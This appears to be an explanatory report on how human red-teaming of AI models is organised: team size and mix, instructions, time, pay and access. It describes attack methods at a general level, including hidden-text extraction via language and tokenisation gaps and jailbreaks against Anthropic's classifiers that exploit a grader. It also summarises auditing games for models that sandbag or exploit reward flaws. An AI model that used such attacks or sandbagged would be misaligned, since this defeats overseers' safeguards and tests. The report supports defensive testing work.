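The work was hard and often upsetting. Participants rated their effort at 8.4 out of 10 on average. Distress and negative feelings both rose, with effect sizes of about 1 (Cohen's *d*, where 0.8 is conventionally large). Participants also became more conscious of the stigma and thought less well of their group, but their individual self-esteem and positive feelings did not change significantly. The researchers recommended follow-up support for five of the 20 because of their reactions.

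Successful attacks could hurt participants because they thought the model was repeating what society privately believed. One said, "it feels like the whole world is speaking to me". Failed attacks could hurt too. A participant whose attacks all failed described the shame of repeatedly trying to get a chatbot to agree that he was inferior.

The evidence for benefits comes from interviews. Participants were proud of their successes, felt they were protecting other people, and said they had learned to trust chatbots less readily. Fourteen wanted more time. These reports deserve some weight, but the participants were volunteers whom the researchers had just taught to see red-teaming as a way of making AI safer.

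The study had no comparison group, so the researchers couldn't separate the effect of reading abuse about oneself from the effect of reading abuse in general. If graduates of Seoul universities had also red-teamed for the same stereotype, the researchers could have compared the two groups' distress and findings. They also didn't follow up with participants, so nobody knows how long the distress lasted.

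To protect participants, the researchers excluded applicants who showed signs of trauma, let people stop at any time with full pay, and provided a meditation break and a debriefing. They measured distress before the break, so the scores don't show whether the break helped. They suggest that future exercises also count safe replies as achievements, because in this one participants succeeded only when a model insulted them.

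### Why developers recruit specialists

OpenAI recruits outside specialists mainly for knowledge that its own staff lack. Ahmad and colleagues give regional politics, law and medicine as examples, and describe how scientists assessed the o1 models' ability to plan biology experiments. A layperson can't tell a workable plan from a plausible one that would fail, and so can't judge how dangerous the answer is. Ahmad and colleagues expect this problem to grow, because judging a more capable model's output takes more knowledge.

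*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that language models are good enough at simple grading tasks, such as spotting hate speech or explicit sexual content, but less reliable on medicine, cybersecurity, and chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. So in several operations, Microsoft's red team asked specialists to assess content that neither its members nor a model could judge.

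Hate speech seems out of place on the list of simple tasks, because it is the category where the judges in STAR differed most by background. Some hate speech is obvious to everyone, but a grader that catches only that kind would miss the indirect remarks that members of the targeted groups noticed.

Specialists can also help without doing the red-teaming. Microsoft's team has been working with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines for testing how chatbots respond to people in distress, such as someone who is bereaved or thinking about self-harm. The guidelines describe scenarios, give examples of acceptable and risky replies, and explain the harm each kind of failure could do. A red-teamer with no clinical training could use them to recognise some dangerous replies, though probably not ones the experts hadn't foreseen.

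Bullwinkel and colleagues also point out that many failures happen to people who aren't attacking the system. They think harmful content is probably worse when an ordinary user gets it by accident than when an attacker extracts it. A specialist, like the ticket clerk with the railway's chatbot, could find such failures by asking ordinary questions.

These reasons are sensible, but the evidence for them consists of examples that the companies chose. Neither company reports comparing what specialists and non-specialists found when given the same model and amount of time. Models have also become far more capable since both accounts were written, which makes their answers harder for people to judge but may also make the models better graders of specialist content.

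### Exercises across languages and cultures

The Singapore exercise tested four models for cultural bias in English and nine regional languages. IMDA and Humane Intelligence, a non-profit, brought together 54 participants from nine countries in November 2024, and another 308 people took part online in December. The in-person group were mainly experts in language and culture, though the institutions that sent the six Japanese participants included Japan's AI Safety Institute and a language-model research centre (University of Tokyo, 2024).

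Participants' knowledge affected the exercise before anyone typed a prompt. In workshops, they listed the prejudices that mattered in their own countries and voted on which to test. The Indian group put caste first, a category missing from the American bias benchmark that the organisers started from.

Sometimes a participant needed local knowledge both to provoke a failure and to recognise it. A Thai red-teamer told the model that an idiom was an insult to stubborn older women, though people often use it for someone skilled through experience. The model accepted the false meaning and repeated it.

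The overall figures don't show how much the experts contributed. Graders accepted 1,335 of the 2,209 replies that the in-person group flagged as biased, and 1,887 of the 3,104 that the online group flagged. Both rates are about 60%, but they measure how often graders agreed with the participants' judgments. A participant who made a hundred failed attempts and flagged one reply that graders accepted would score 100%.

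The same problem affects the comparison between languages. Graders accepted 67.2% of flagged replies in regional languages and 49.2% in English, which IMDA treats as a tentative sign that safeguards are weaker outside English. But staff linked to the agency graded the English replies, while an annotator from each country graded the replies in that country's language. If local graders notice more, the regional figure would be higher even if the models behaved the same in every language.

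Local graders can also see bias where there may be none. One flagged reply suggested cities in Bihar to a man from that Indian state who was looking for a partner. The report's writers later thought this suggestion was probably reasonable. Other prompts forced a model to choose between two groups, and it may simply have picked the first one named. Red-teamers could check this by reversing the order of the groups.

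In the 2026 exercise, more than 80 people from 14 countries tried to make AI applications reveal hidden text (IMDA, *Challenge Report*, 2026). Success was easy to verify, so the exercise largely avoided arguments about harm. Participants included AI researchers, security specialists, linguists and sociologists, and all received technical training first. They attempted the same seven tasks in English and in their own language.

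| What the attack exploited | Success rate in English | Average success rate in regional languages |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps in the application's understanding of a language | 48% | 59% |
| The way it breaks text into pieces | 22% | 53% |
| Politeness, authority and local customs | 38% | 26% |
| Its willingness to accept the user's framing of a task | 46% | 47% |

Overall, the applications were more vulnerable in regional languages than in English. But attacks based on social and cultural norms, where local knowledge ought to help most, worked less often in regional languages. People chose their own attacks, so the rates come from different prompts and are weak evidence against the value of cultural knowledge. They suggest that the main problem was the applications' poor command of the regional languages.

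In the most extreme case, reported in IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), a participant needed more than an hour and 58 techniques to break an application in English but only one simple question in Khmer. Some of that difference could come from practice if the participant tried English first. Vietnamese participants quickly found a weakness when using their own language, but exploiting it didn't work nearly as well in others, such as Malay.

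Microsoft had a more encouraging result when it tested its Phi-3.5 models in Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. Although the final stage of training had been only in English, refusals carried over to the other languages surprisingly well. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because developers have far more training text in those three languages than in Khmer.

Both Singapore exercises compared languages, and neither included outsiders working through translation. Their results are a good reason to test in each language that a product supports, but they don't show how much more a native speaker would find than a skilled attacker with a translation tool.

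### Whether the expert needs to attack

Specialists may be poor attackers, so a chatbot that withstands them isn't necessarily safe. The Singapore organisers taught their language and culture experts how to evaluate a model because they didn't expect them to know already. Most of the Korean participants got stuck at first and improved only after one attack had worked.

Detailed instructions can make up for some of this inexperience, but Weidinger and colleagues warn that such detail may also keep experts from using what they know. They suggest offering experts the generated instructions as starting points rather than requirements.

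The case against matching attackers to targets by identity is stronger. In STAR, people who tried to provoke abuse about their own group succeeded about as often as outsiders. The Korean participants found such attacks distressing. These results suggest that asking people to provoke abuse about their own group may distress them without measurably improving the attacks. Skilled attackers could provoke the replies instead, and members of the affected group could judge them. The judges would still have to read the abuse, but they wouldn't have to think of ways to provoke it.

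This division of labour could have drawbacks that STAR didn't measure. STAR gave its red-teamers a rule to break and a group to target, so it tested whether insiders were better at hitting a target someone else had chosen, but not whether they would choose better targets, as the Indian participants did when they asked to test for caste. Insiders and outsiders with equal success rates could also be finding different failures. And if the Korean participants were right that they knew from experience what to ask next, a judge who sees only the finished conversation can't ask those questions.

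## How many testers are needed, and in what mix

Two red-teamers who find the same failures are worth little more than one, even if both are very good. An organiser deciding how many people to hire therefore needs to know how likely each person is to find a given failure and how much their findings will overlap.

### The coverage formula

Suppose that 40% of red-teamers would think of offering wrong guesses to the homework tutor that gives away answers, that the tutor reveals the answer in 70% of those conversations, and that half of the people who see this recognise it as a failure. With one attempt each, every red-teamer has a 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.14 chance of finding the failure.

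Call that chance *p*. One tester misses the failure with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* testers working independently all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that at least one of them finds it is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 0.14, five testers have a 53% chance of finding the failure, and 16 have just over a 90% chance. For a rarer failure with *p* = 0.02, five testers have only about a 10% chance, 50 have about a 64% chance, and it would take 114 to reach 90%.

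The formula became well known through usability research, which looks for features of a product that confuse its users. In *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, Nielsen and Landauer (1993) fitted it to 11 studies in which people tried out an interface or inspected it for problems. The average *p* was 0.31, so five people should find about 84% of the problems. The popular rule that five users are enough comes from this result.

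The paper itself gives less support to a universal number of testers. Its values of *p* ranged from 0.12 to 0.58, so five people would find anywhere from 47% to 99% of the problems. In one test of an office program, 15 users ran into 145 problems, and 76 affected only one user each, which suggests a sixteenth user would have run into new ones. Nielsen and Landauer favoured small tests partly because developers can fix what they find and test again. On their cost figures for a medium-to-large project, three or four people gave the best return per dollar, but adding people remained worthwhile up to about 15.

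MeasuringU's *Will Five Users Really Find 85% Of All Usability Problems?* adds that the 85% figure applies only to problems that affect at least 31% of users, and that the formula doesn't suit open-ended exploratory tasks. Both points matter for AI red-teaming, because the task is very open-ended and the worst failures may be ones that very few people would run into.

### Why the average misleads

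Suppose a medical chatbot has equal numbers of two kinds of failure, jailbreaks and dangerous advice. A skilled attacker has a 27% chance of finding each jailbreak but only a 1% chance of noticing each piece of dangerous advice. A doctor's chances are the other way round. Everyone averages 14%, but the teams do very differently:

| Team | Jailbreaks found | Dangerous advice found | All failures found | Formula with *p* = 0.14 |
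|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 attackers | 85% | 6% | 45% | 60% |
| 20 attackers | 99.8% | 18% | 59% | 95% |
| 3 attackers and 3 doctors | 62% | 62% | 62% | 60% |

The 20 attackers find slightly less than the mixed team of six because they keep finding the same jailbreaks. The average doesn't show this overlap. Once a team has found the easy failures, those left are mostly ones its members are bad at finding.

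Groups of real testers also find fewer faults than the formula predicts. Mäntylä and Itkonen reanalysed the first two jEdit experiments, in which all the testers were students. In a two-hour session, the average student found 14% of the known faults in one set of features. The formula predicts that five students would find 53%, but random groups of five found about 36%. For ten students, the formula predicts 78%, but they found 47%. Forty students found about 75%, although the formula predicts nearly 100%. These percentages count only known faults, so the true coverage may have been lower.

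### Estimating what nobody has found

*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) explains that AI red-teamers usually use "coverage" to mean looking across the whole range of possible harms, often with the help of a list of categories. A team can test every category and still miss most of the failures in each one. The overlap between testers' findings gives some evidence of how many failures they have missed.

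Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population from the overlap between two samples, a method called capture-recapture. If they mark and release 50 fish, then later catch 40 and find marks on 10, they estimate that the lake contains 50 × 40 / 10 = 200 fish. The same method can estimate how many failures testers have missed. If one tester finds 12 failures, another finds 10, and 4 are the same, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 4 = 30. The pair has found 18, so about 12 remain undiscovered.

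This estimate works only if the testers are independent and all failures are equally easy to find. Otherwise both testers find the easy ones, the overlap is large, and the estimate is too low. On average, one jEdit student found 7.6 faults and two found 12.1 between them, so about 3.1 were found by both. That gives an estimated total of 19 faults, but the researchers knew of about 54. Five students typically found 19, so a manager who trusted the estimate would have stopped at five, believing no faults were left.

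Good–Turing estimation uses the overlap between reports to estimate the chance that the next one will describe a new defect. That chance is roughly the share of reports so far that describe a defect reported only once. If 8 out of 100 reports do, the chance is about 8%. The method uses these defects because they are the best available evidence about defects nobody has reported yet.

Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, recommend this estimate for deciding when to release software. They point out that a count of remaining defects would not reflect how many users are at risk, since ten defects behind an obscure menu threaten fewer users than one on the sign-in screen.

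However, their "upper bound" holds only on average. In one simulation, with 20 equally common bugs and 50 encounters, the estimate averaged 8.1% and the true risk averaged 7.7%, but the estimate was below the true risk in 43% of the samples. A developer has only one sample, so the estimate isn't the guarantee that the title suggests.

The estimate also applies only to the kind of person who made the reports, so red-teamers' reports help predict what the next red-teamer will find, but not what the next ordinary user will. To make the estimate, organisers have to keep duplicate reports, which many would rather throw away, and decide which reports describe the same failure. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) uses a version of Good–Turing to estimate how much language models know but haven't yet expressed, not how many failures a red team has missed.

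### An estimate for a real network

In the live penetration-testing trial, ten professionals made 69 valid reports of 49 distinct weaknesses. Lin and colleagues didn't estimate how many weaknesses the testers missed, so the figures below are this report's own rough calculation from their published list of findings.

Matching the reports by title and rating suggests that about 40 weaknesses were each reported by only one tester. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that a similar tester's next valid finding would have been new is therefore 40 / 69, or 58%. That finding might also have been important, because six of the 11 critical weaknesses each seem to have been reported by only one tester.

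Estimating the total is much harder. For more than two testers, a common formula, developed by the statistician Anne Chao, is:

estimated total = *D* + *f*₁² / (2 × *f*₂)

Here *D* is the number of distinct weaknesses found, *f*₁ is the number that exactly one tester found, and *f*₂ is the number that exactly two found. The result depends heavily on *f*₂, which is small in this trial and hard to pin down. P1 reported a directory server that anyone could query, which may or may not be the one that P3 and P5 reported. P3's "directory listing" and P9's "directory traversal" may also be the same weakness or different ones. Two ways of settling these questions give the published total of 49:

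| Reading of the list | *f*₁ | *f*₂ | Estimated total | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1's server is different, and P3 and P9 found the same weakness | 40 | 6 | 182 | 100 to 400 |
| P1's server is the same, and P3 and P9 found different weaknesses | 41 | 4 | 259 | 120 to 670 |

Reading a couple of titles differently adds 77 weaknesses to the estimated total. Given the intervals, the ten professionals may have found half of the network's weaknesses or fewer than a tenth. The Good–Turing figure hardly changes (58% or 59%), so it is safer to use.

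The human testers missed some problems. Lin and colleagues also ran AI agents on the network, and at least four of the best agent's nine valid findings match nothing the human testers reported. These include a critical weakness in the servers that translate web addresses and a file server hosting malware.

Nobody seems to have published such an estimate for an AI red-team exercise. It would be harder to make, because two differently worded jailbreaks are harder to match than two reports about the same server.

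### Larger crowds

An organiser with a budget of ten hours can hire one person for ten hours or five people for two hours each. Mäntylä and Itkonen compared the 79 jEdit students who had a two-hour limit with the 51 from the following year, who had no limit and took 9.9 hours on average. Five time-limited students together found 19.3 faults on average, 71% more than the 11.3 found by one student with no limit. Even two time-limited students, with four hours between them, found slightly more than one student with no limit.

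Different people notice different things, but other factors may also explain the result. The time limit may have made students work faster, and people stop seeing faults in something they have stared at for hours. The students with no time limit may also have kept going long after it was useful, since more than half of their grade for the exercise depended on how many faults they found. They worked at home and reported their own hours, so the two groups differed in more than the time limit.

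Large crowds also produce many duplicate and invalid reports. The tenth student added about one new fault, 5 to 10 duplicates, and one to four reports that were wrong or incomprehensible. To find the best crowd size, Mäntylä and Itkonen combined the share of faults found with the share of reports that were valid. If duplicates took no effort to process, the best size was 17 or 22 time-limited testers, depending on the features. If a duplicate was as bad as an invalid report, the best size was only 5 or 7.

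Their score weights coverage and validity equally and ignores severity. A developer worried about one catastrophic failure should accept far more duplicates than a developer improving a text editor.

Much larger crowds take part in bug bounties, in which companies pay outsiders to report vulnerabilities. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) examined 35 public programmes on the HackerOne platform. The number of bugs found in a programme grew with the number of researchers to the power of 1.10, so a programme with twice as many researchers found about 2.1 times as many bugs.

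That result seems to favour large crowds, and it contradicts the coverage formula, in which each new person adds less than the last. But it doesn't show what would happen if one company doubled its own crowd, because the study compared different programmes. A huge company attracts more researchers than a small one, and it also has more software with bugs in it. The data also came from rewards, so people who searched and found nothing appear to be missing.

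Trends within each programme are more informative. Discoveries peaked soon after launch, and by week ten the typical rate had fallen to about 40% of the first week's. Researchers found it increasingly hard to find another bug in the same programme, and they moved to new programmes. Maillart and colleagues conclude that each person brings a particular set of skills and eventually exhausts what those skills can find. They advise companies to put more effort into recruiting newcomers than into keeping people who have already done well. But boredom, competition and software fixes could produce the same decline, and none of the data concern AI models.

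### A stronger tester or a different one

Suppose the medical chatbot's developer already has six attackers and can hire one more person. An attacker twice as good as the others, with a 54% chance of finding each jailbreak and a 2% chance of noticing each piece of dangerous advice, would raise coverage from 45% to 50%. An ordinary doctor would raise it to 58%. But if the developer had no testers yet, the attacker would find 28% of the failures and the doctor only 14%. The larger the team, the more a new tester's value depends on finding failures the others miss, rather than on how many they would find alone.

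Usability studies show how much testers' ability can affect what they find. In *Finding Usability Problems Through Heuristic Evaluation*, Nielsen (1992) had three groups inspect a telephone banking system. The table gives the share of the problems that individuals and pairs found, as Mäntylä and Itkonen report it.

| Inspectors | One person | Two people |
|---|---|---|
| Non-specialists | 22% | 34% |
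| Usability specialists | 41% | 62% |
| Specialists who also knew this kind of interface | 60% | 81% |

One person with both kinds of expertise found almost as many problems as two ordinary specialists. The ability to find problems also seems to carry over from one task to the next. Nielsen and Landauer cite a correlation of 0.57 between the number of problems inspectors found in one interface and the number they found in another.

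The evidence for combining different techniques is more mixed. In the experiment by Wood and colleagues, two testers using different techniques found 74.8% of the faults, compared with 72.1% for two using the same technique. Having a second tester mattered far more than the choice of technique. Biffl and Halling, whom Mäntylä and Itkonen also cite, studied people inspecting requirements documents. In teams of five or more, mixing inspection methods helped more than adding another person, while in smaller teams adding a person helped more. This pattern fits the chatbot example, but the difference was statistically significant only for teams of eight or more, and then only by a lenient standard.

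These studies varied people's methods, which is a narrower difference than that between an attacker and a doctor. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* calls for more diverse teams and notes that most red-teamers employed by companies know little about linguistics, culture, law or ethics. The argument is sensible, but neither that paper nor STAR measured what a more diverse team would find.

The right choice also depends on what the developer wants to know. Mäntylä and Itkonen draw on the psychologist Ivan Steiner, who distinguished tasks like pushing a car, where everyone's effort adds up, from tasks like solving a maths problem, where one person with the answer is enough. They put software testing in the first group. Red-teaming can belong to either. If a developer wants to know whether anybody can get a model to explain one particular dangerous procedure, a single success answers the question,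 so having the best attacker available matters a great deal. If it wants a broad list of a product's failures, it needs people who will find different ones.

### Working separately or together

The testers in Mäntylä and Itkonen's crowds all worked alone, and the researchers pooled their results afterwards. Testers might do better if they talked, since they could divide up the work and avoid duplicates, but they may also settle on the same few ideas and lose the variety that made the crowd useful. Mäntylä and Itkonen mention both possibilities and leave the question to future research.

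AI red-teamers copy each other, as the Tensor Trust players did. Copying spreads a good attack quickly, which raises everyone's success rate, but it may leave the group trying fewer kinds of attack. An organiser could have people work alone at first, record what each finds, and then let them share and build on it. That would also preserve the independent findings that capture-recapture needs.

No AI exercise appears to have tested how many testers are needed or in what mix, or to have randomly assigned people to teams of different sizes. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviews 228 works on AI red-teaming, 38 of which involved manual red-teaming. The exercises ranged from in-person group events to small online tasks that people do whenever they like. But the paper's own experiment used AI attackers and varied only their instructions.

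Researchers could use existing data to study testers who work separately. For example, they could draw random groups of 5, 20 or 100 workers from Anthropic's published attacks and count how many kinds of failure each group found. Comparing separate with joint work would take a new experiment in which members of some teams share a chat channel from the start, members of other teams work alone, and everyone has the same time and target model. The organisers would have to compare how many different failures each team found, because a team that shared one good jailbreak could have the highest attack success rate but find the fewest different failures.

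## How instructions, time, access and pay change the findings

The same red-teamers may find different failures depending on what the organiser asks for, how long they have, how much of the system they can see, and what they are paid for. The best experimental evidence is on instructions, although the attackers in that experiment were language models. Most of the evidence on time, access and pay comes from exercises that changed several things at once, so it is hard to tell which change caused a result.

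### What the instructions ask for

Feffer and colleagues compared the instructions behind 228 exercises and automated methods, and found that they differ in thirteen ways. Two exercises that test the same system for the same harm can therefore give red-teamers very different instructions. Four of the differences concern the text itself: its length, how narrowly it names a risk, whether it gives examples, and whether it defines harm. The other nine concern the exercise: who can take part, what they attack, what they mustn't do, whether they also judge the replies, how organisers measure success, what form a report takes, the limits on time and attempts, whether everyone works at once, and the rewards. Some organisers gave people 30 minutes and others two weeks.

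To see whether this matters, the researchers took the instructions from five exercises with human red-teamers: Anthropic's crowd exercise, the Korean study of stereotypes, the penetration-testing trial on a university network, the 2025 agent contest, and an exercise in which Meta asked people to get a chatbot to use offensive language.

A language model rewrote each of the five texts into nine versions, one for each combination of three kinds of harm (to people's autonomy, bodies or minds) and three levels of detail, which gave 45 sets of instructions. For physical harm, the broadest version named only physical harm, the middle one asked for loss of life, and the narrowest also asked for directions for making a particular poison.

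The same language model then wrote 100 attacks from each set, and an automated method refined them against five target models. This produced 22,500 attacks, of which 20,812 gave usable results. Another model graded the replies from 1 to 10, and a grade of 6 or more counted as a success.

| Property of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Examples | 21.7% with, 14.4% without |
| Definitions of harm | 15.1% with, 18.7% without |
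| Length | 18.0% short, 14.9% medium, 19.2% long |
| How precisely they name the risk | 18.3% broad, 16.1% middle, 17.3% narrow |

The researchers assigned only the kind of harm and the level of detail. Examples and definitions came with the five original texts, so the evidence about their effects is observational and rests on a comparison of five texts, however many attacks the study ran. Only two of the five contain examples, and only two define harm. Meta's text, one of the two that define harm, also tells people to avoid clearly offensive wording and to keep messages under about 30 words. If the rewritten versions kept those restrictions, the restrictions could have weakened the attacks regardless of the definitions.

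Feffer and colleagues suggest that an example gives the attacker a pattern to copy, while a definition may trigger a refusal. If the attacking model refused, the refusal explanation wouldn't apply to people. A definition might well help a person, as it helped the DEF CON prize-winner who wrote the best report after asking an organiser what a "flaw" was.

The result for length is also shaky. Long instructions did best in the raw figures, but short ones did best once the statistical model adjusted for the other properties. Medium-length instructions did worst either way. The researchers suggest that short instructions leave the attacker free, long ones supply useful material, and medium ones restrict the attacker without helping enough. This explanation fits the results, but the researchers came up with it after seeing them.

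Narrowing the instructions had opposite effects on different types of harm, which the overall figures don't show. As the instructions became narrower, the success rate fell from 19.2% to 15.3% for harm to autonomy and from 14.6% to 12.5% for physical harm. For psychological harm, it fell from 20.7% to 16.0%, then rose to 22.7% with the narrowest instructions. The decline was clearest for GLM-5.2, the largest target, where attacks aimed at physical harm succeeded 13.9% of the time with broad instructions and only about 5% with either narrower version. Naming a notorious danger probably makes a well-guarded model refuse. The broad instructions may also have produced milder failures, but the success rate doesn't measure severity.

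The researchers did at least control precision, but they had only 15 rewritten texts at each level. Their statistical model allowed for differences between the original texts, the harms and the targets, but not for quirks in the wording of each rewritten text, so it probably makes gaps of one or two percentage points look more certain than they are.

Among these models and harms, the kind of harm attackers were told to look for mattered nearly as much as the model they attacked. The odds of success typically shifted by a factor of about 1.31 from one target model to another, and by about 1.24 from one kind of harm to another. For an attack with a 17% chance of success, those shifts would raise it to about 21% and 20%. The main patterns also appeared when the researchers repeated the study with a stronger model from an unnamed developer. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) similarly reports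 that what models elicit when they audit other models can depend on the context they get.

None of this shows how people would respond, as Feffer and colleagues acknowledge. The 21.7% is also not enough to conclude that red-teamers need examples, which people may copy at the expense of variety. Anthropic's instructions to its crowdworkers didn't mention code, and none of their attacks involved it. This is a single case, but it involved human attackers, and it supports Feffer and colleagues' warning that an exercise can't establish the absence of harms that participants weren't asked to look for.

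### Missions, time boxes and debriefs

Software testers deliberately set some of these conditions in session-based test management, a way of running exploratory testing. A tester receives a written mission, works on it without interruption for a fixed time (the "time box"), and then discusses the results with a colleague in a debrief.

The railway with the refund chatbot could give a tester a 90-minute mission to find out whether the chatbot pays passengers correctly when the railway cancels a train. She is given the problem but thinks of the questions herself. She keeps notes on what she tries, how long she spends setting up, and anything odd outside the mission. In the debrief, her colleague asks what she covered, what she didn't get to, and why she believes a particular answer is wrong. If she never asked about return tickets, that can be the next mission.

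Missions and debriefs address two of the complaints about unscripted testing. The list of missions shows a manager what testers have covered, though less exactly than a list of test cases would. The debrief gives a second person a chance to recognise a failure the tester missed. For instance, a former ticket clerk could catch the £50 refund that the tester had accepted.

A mission can be too narrow, just as the detailed settings in Google DeepMind's STAR exercise might keep experts from using what they know. A time limit keeps a tester from spending all day on an idea that isn't working, but it can also cut off ideas that need a full day or several weeks.

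### Months of work on one defence

Anthropic's bounties show how long the hardest failures can take to find. They tested Constitutional Classifiers, models that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs and block dangerous material, in this case mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Red-teamers had to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to a whole set of forbidden questions.

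*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the original bounty. Anthropic received 800 applications and invited 405 people, of whom about 183 actively participated over two months. A report could earn up to $15,000, depending on how many of the ten questions it got answered. The researchers estimate that participants worked 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. Anthropic paid out $95,000, or about $20 an hour if that estimate is right, and no participant was guaranteed payment.

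None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give, although nine contained answers to more than six. This prototype was so strict that it would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it harder to break.

Pay clearly shaped what people submitted, as prizes did in the agent contest. A model grader compared each answer with a list of key points, and an answer earned money if it scored half as well as an unprotected model's. According to Sharma and colleagues, the best reports mostly exploited this grading. Some reworded a dangerous question until it was nearly innocent, and others drew out very long answers that were bound to include some of the points. The researchers think participants might have found stronger attacks if payment had required more than half the detail.

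The choice of questions also affected the results. More than 30 reports answered the easiest question and only four answered the hardest, so an organiser could make the same defence look much stronger or weaker by picking different questions.

One report at first seemed to have beaten all ten, but a programming error was letting through up to 128 tokens (short pieces of text) after the classifier had flagged an answer. The researchers didn't count this as a defeat for the classifiers, which is fair, though an attacker wouldn't care which part of the system had failed.

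Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, was disappointed that Anthropic had made a single universal jailbreak the goal, since a method that worked on only some of the questions would also reveal worrying gaps. The bounty did pay for partial success, so people had a reason to report such methods. But the headline result, that nobody found a universal jailbreak, doesn't include these partial successes.

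Anthropic's post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which has the same title as the paper, reports on a public demo that ran from 3 to 10 February 2025. It had eight questions about chemical weapons, which participants had to pass one level at a time. Anthropic counted 339 participants, who spent about 3,700 hours on it. The same number passed the first level, so the count may leave out everyone who failed there. Nobody cleared every level in the first five days, but four entrants did on the sixth and seventh. One of the four was a team of two with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four entrants $55,000 in total.

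The main prizes were announced only on 5 February, after the demo had started. The money may have attracted better attackers or made them try harder, but the timing fits equally well with the job taking most of a week. Without a similar unpaid group to compare, nobody can tell which explanation is right.

The open crowd's success within a week can't be compared directly with the selected experts' failure over two months, because the exercises had different questions and probably classifiers of different strictness. The feedback was also very different. For most of the bounty, participants could resubmit a report once, after learning which answers had passed. In the demo, participants got results immediately from an automatic grader, which Anthropic says made their task easier than a real attacker's.

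### Later rounds with higher rewards

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report further bounties on four versions of the defence, with top rewards of $25,000 to $35,000. They count a method as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it gets at least six of eight questions answered in half the detail an unprotected model gives, and as a universal jailbreak if it does this for all eight.

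| Version of the defence | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 queries | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and replies | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 4 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 1 |
| A cheap classifier that passes suspicious chats to a better one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0 |
| The final version, which also reads the model's internal activity | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

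The counts are tiny, so the steady fall in the rate is weak evidence that newer versions are harder to break. If the oldest and newest versions were equally easy to break, the 14 vulnerabilities in those two rows would fall at random among all the queries, and the newest version would have one or none about 15% of the time.

Anthropic also changed the rules for the last two versions. It raised the top reward to $35,000, paid more for universal jailbreaks and less for partial ones, and replaced four of the questions. It also let people query the model without using up credits, and showed them the old questions and their grading rubrics. Cunningham and colleagues found that the sample questions and rubrics improved the reports, though they give no figures. Better information should lead to more discoveries, but lower pay for partial success could discourage people from reporting a method that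 worked on six questions, or from looking for one. So it isn't clear whether the new rules made the later versions look stronger or weaker than they were.

The people who found the four universal jailbreaks against the oldest version reported spending an average of 27 hours on each, and the one against the next version took 100 hours. A 45-minute session is too short to find attacks like these, however good the instructions.

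Even those figures are too optimistic for planning, because they cover only people who succeeded. The one person who found a high-risk vulnerability in the final version needed 30 hours, but the whole group spent an estimated 1,736 hours. At that rate, a typical participant who worked for 30 hours would have had less than a 2% chance of finding one. A developer who hired one red-teamer for a week, and was told that nothing had been found, would have learned very little about whether such an attack existed.

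### What red-teamers can see and use

The table shows zero universal jailbreaks for the third version, but expert red-teamers working outside the bounty found some, with a lot of effort and the help of automated tools. They may have been more skilled than the bounty hunters, had better tools or spent longer, and the paper doesn't separate these explanations. Even with a large reward on offer and half a million queries, bounty hunters can miss universal jailbreaks that other people can find.

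Access includes how many queries red-teamers can make, whether they learn how the defences work, and whether they can look inside the model. Those with "black-box" access see only its inputs and outputs. Anthropic told its first bounty hunters how the classifiers fitted together, so they knew more than most outside attackers would.

In an auditing game, organisers plant a hidden behaviour in a model and ask people who don't know what it is to find it. Because the organisers know the answer, these games offer a way to study how access changes the findings. *AuditBench* (2026) reports that in a 2025 game by Marks and colleagues, three of four teams found a hidden tendency to exploit flaws in how training rewarded the model. In a later game, black-box access wasn't enough to identify models that were sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on a test.

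These two results don't prove that access to a model's insides makes the difference, because the games had different people hunting for different behaviours, and sandbagging may just be harder to spot. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) acknowledges that one game can establish little. The game had ten models and a single team of auditors, who couldn't repeat the exercise once they knew the answers, so the researchers could not estimate a detection rate. Some of the most promising methods also came up only afterwards, when everyone knew which models were sandbagging. Each game is best treated as a case study. To measure the effect of access, researchers would need to assign many teams at random to different tools and have them all work on the same models.

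Knowing more about the system may not always help, either. A red-teamer in China told researchers that colleagues who know how the developers trained a model tend to search along the same lines as the developers, which makes them less creative and more likely to run into the model's defences. The bounty hunters' sample questions might have had a similar effect, making reports better but more alike.

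### Findings the organisation doesn't want

Even with good instructions, plenty of time and full access, an exercise can achieve little if the organisation doesn't want to know about failures. The red-teamer who worried about creativity was one of 17 people interviewed for *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025). All were in China and either red-teamed generative AI or worked closely with people who did. More than half had less than a year's experience, and the researchers found them through social networks and personal recommendations. The interviews describe what can go wrong, but they can't show how often it does or how many failures went undiscovered as a result. They also give only the red-teamers' side.

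Eleven interviewees described red-teaming that started after the software was built, and four described it starting just before release. By then, a serious finding means expensive rework and perhaps a delayed launch. One red-teamer recalled that on the fifth day of testing, his boss hinted that they should let the defending team win to avoid trouble later.

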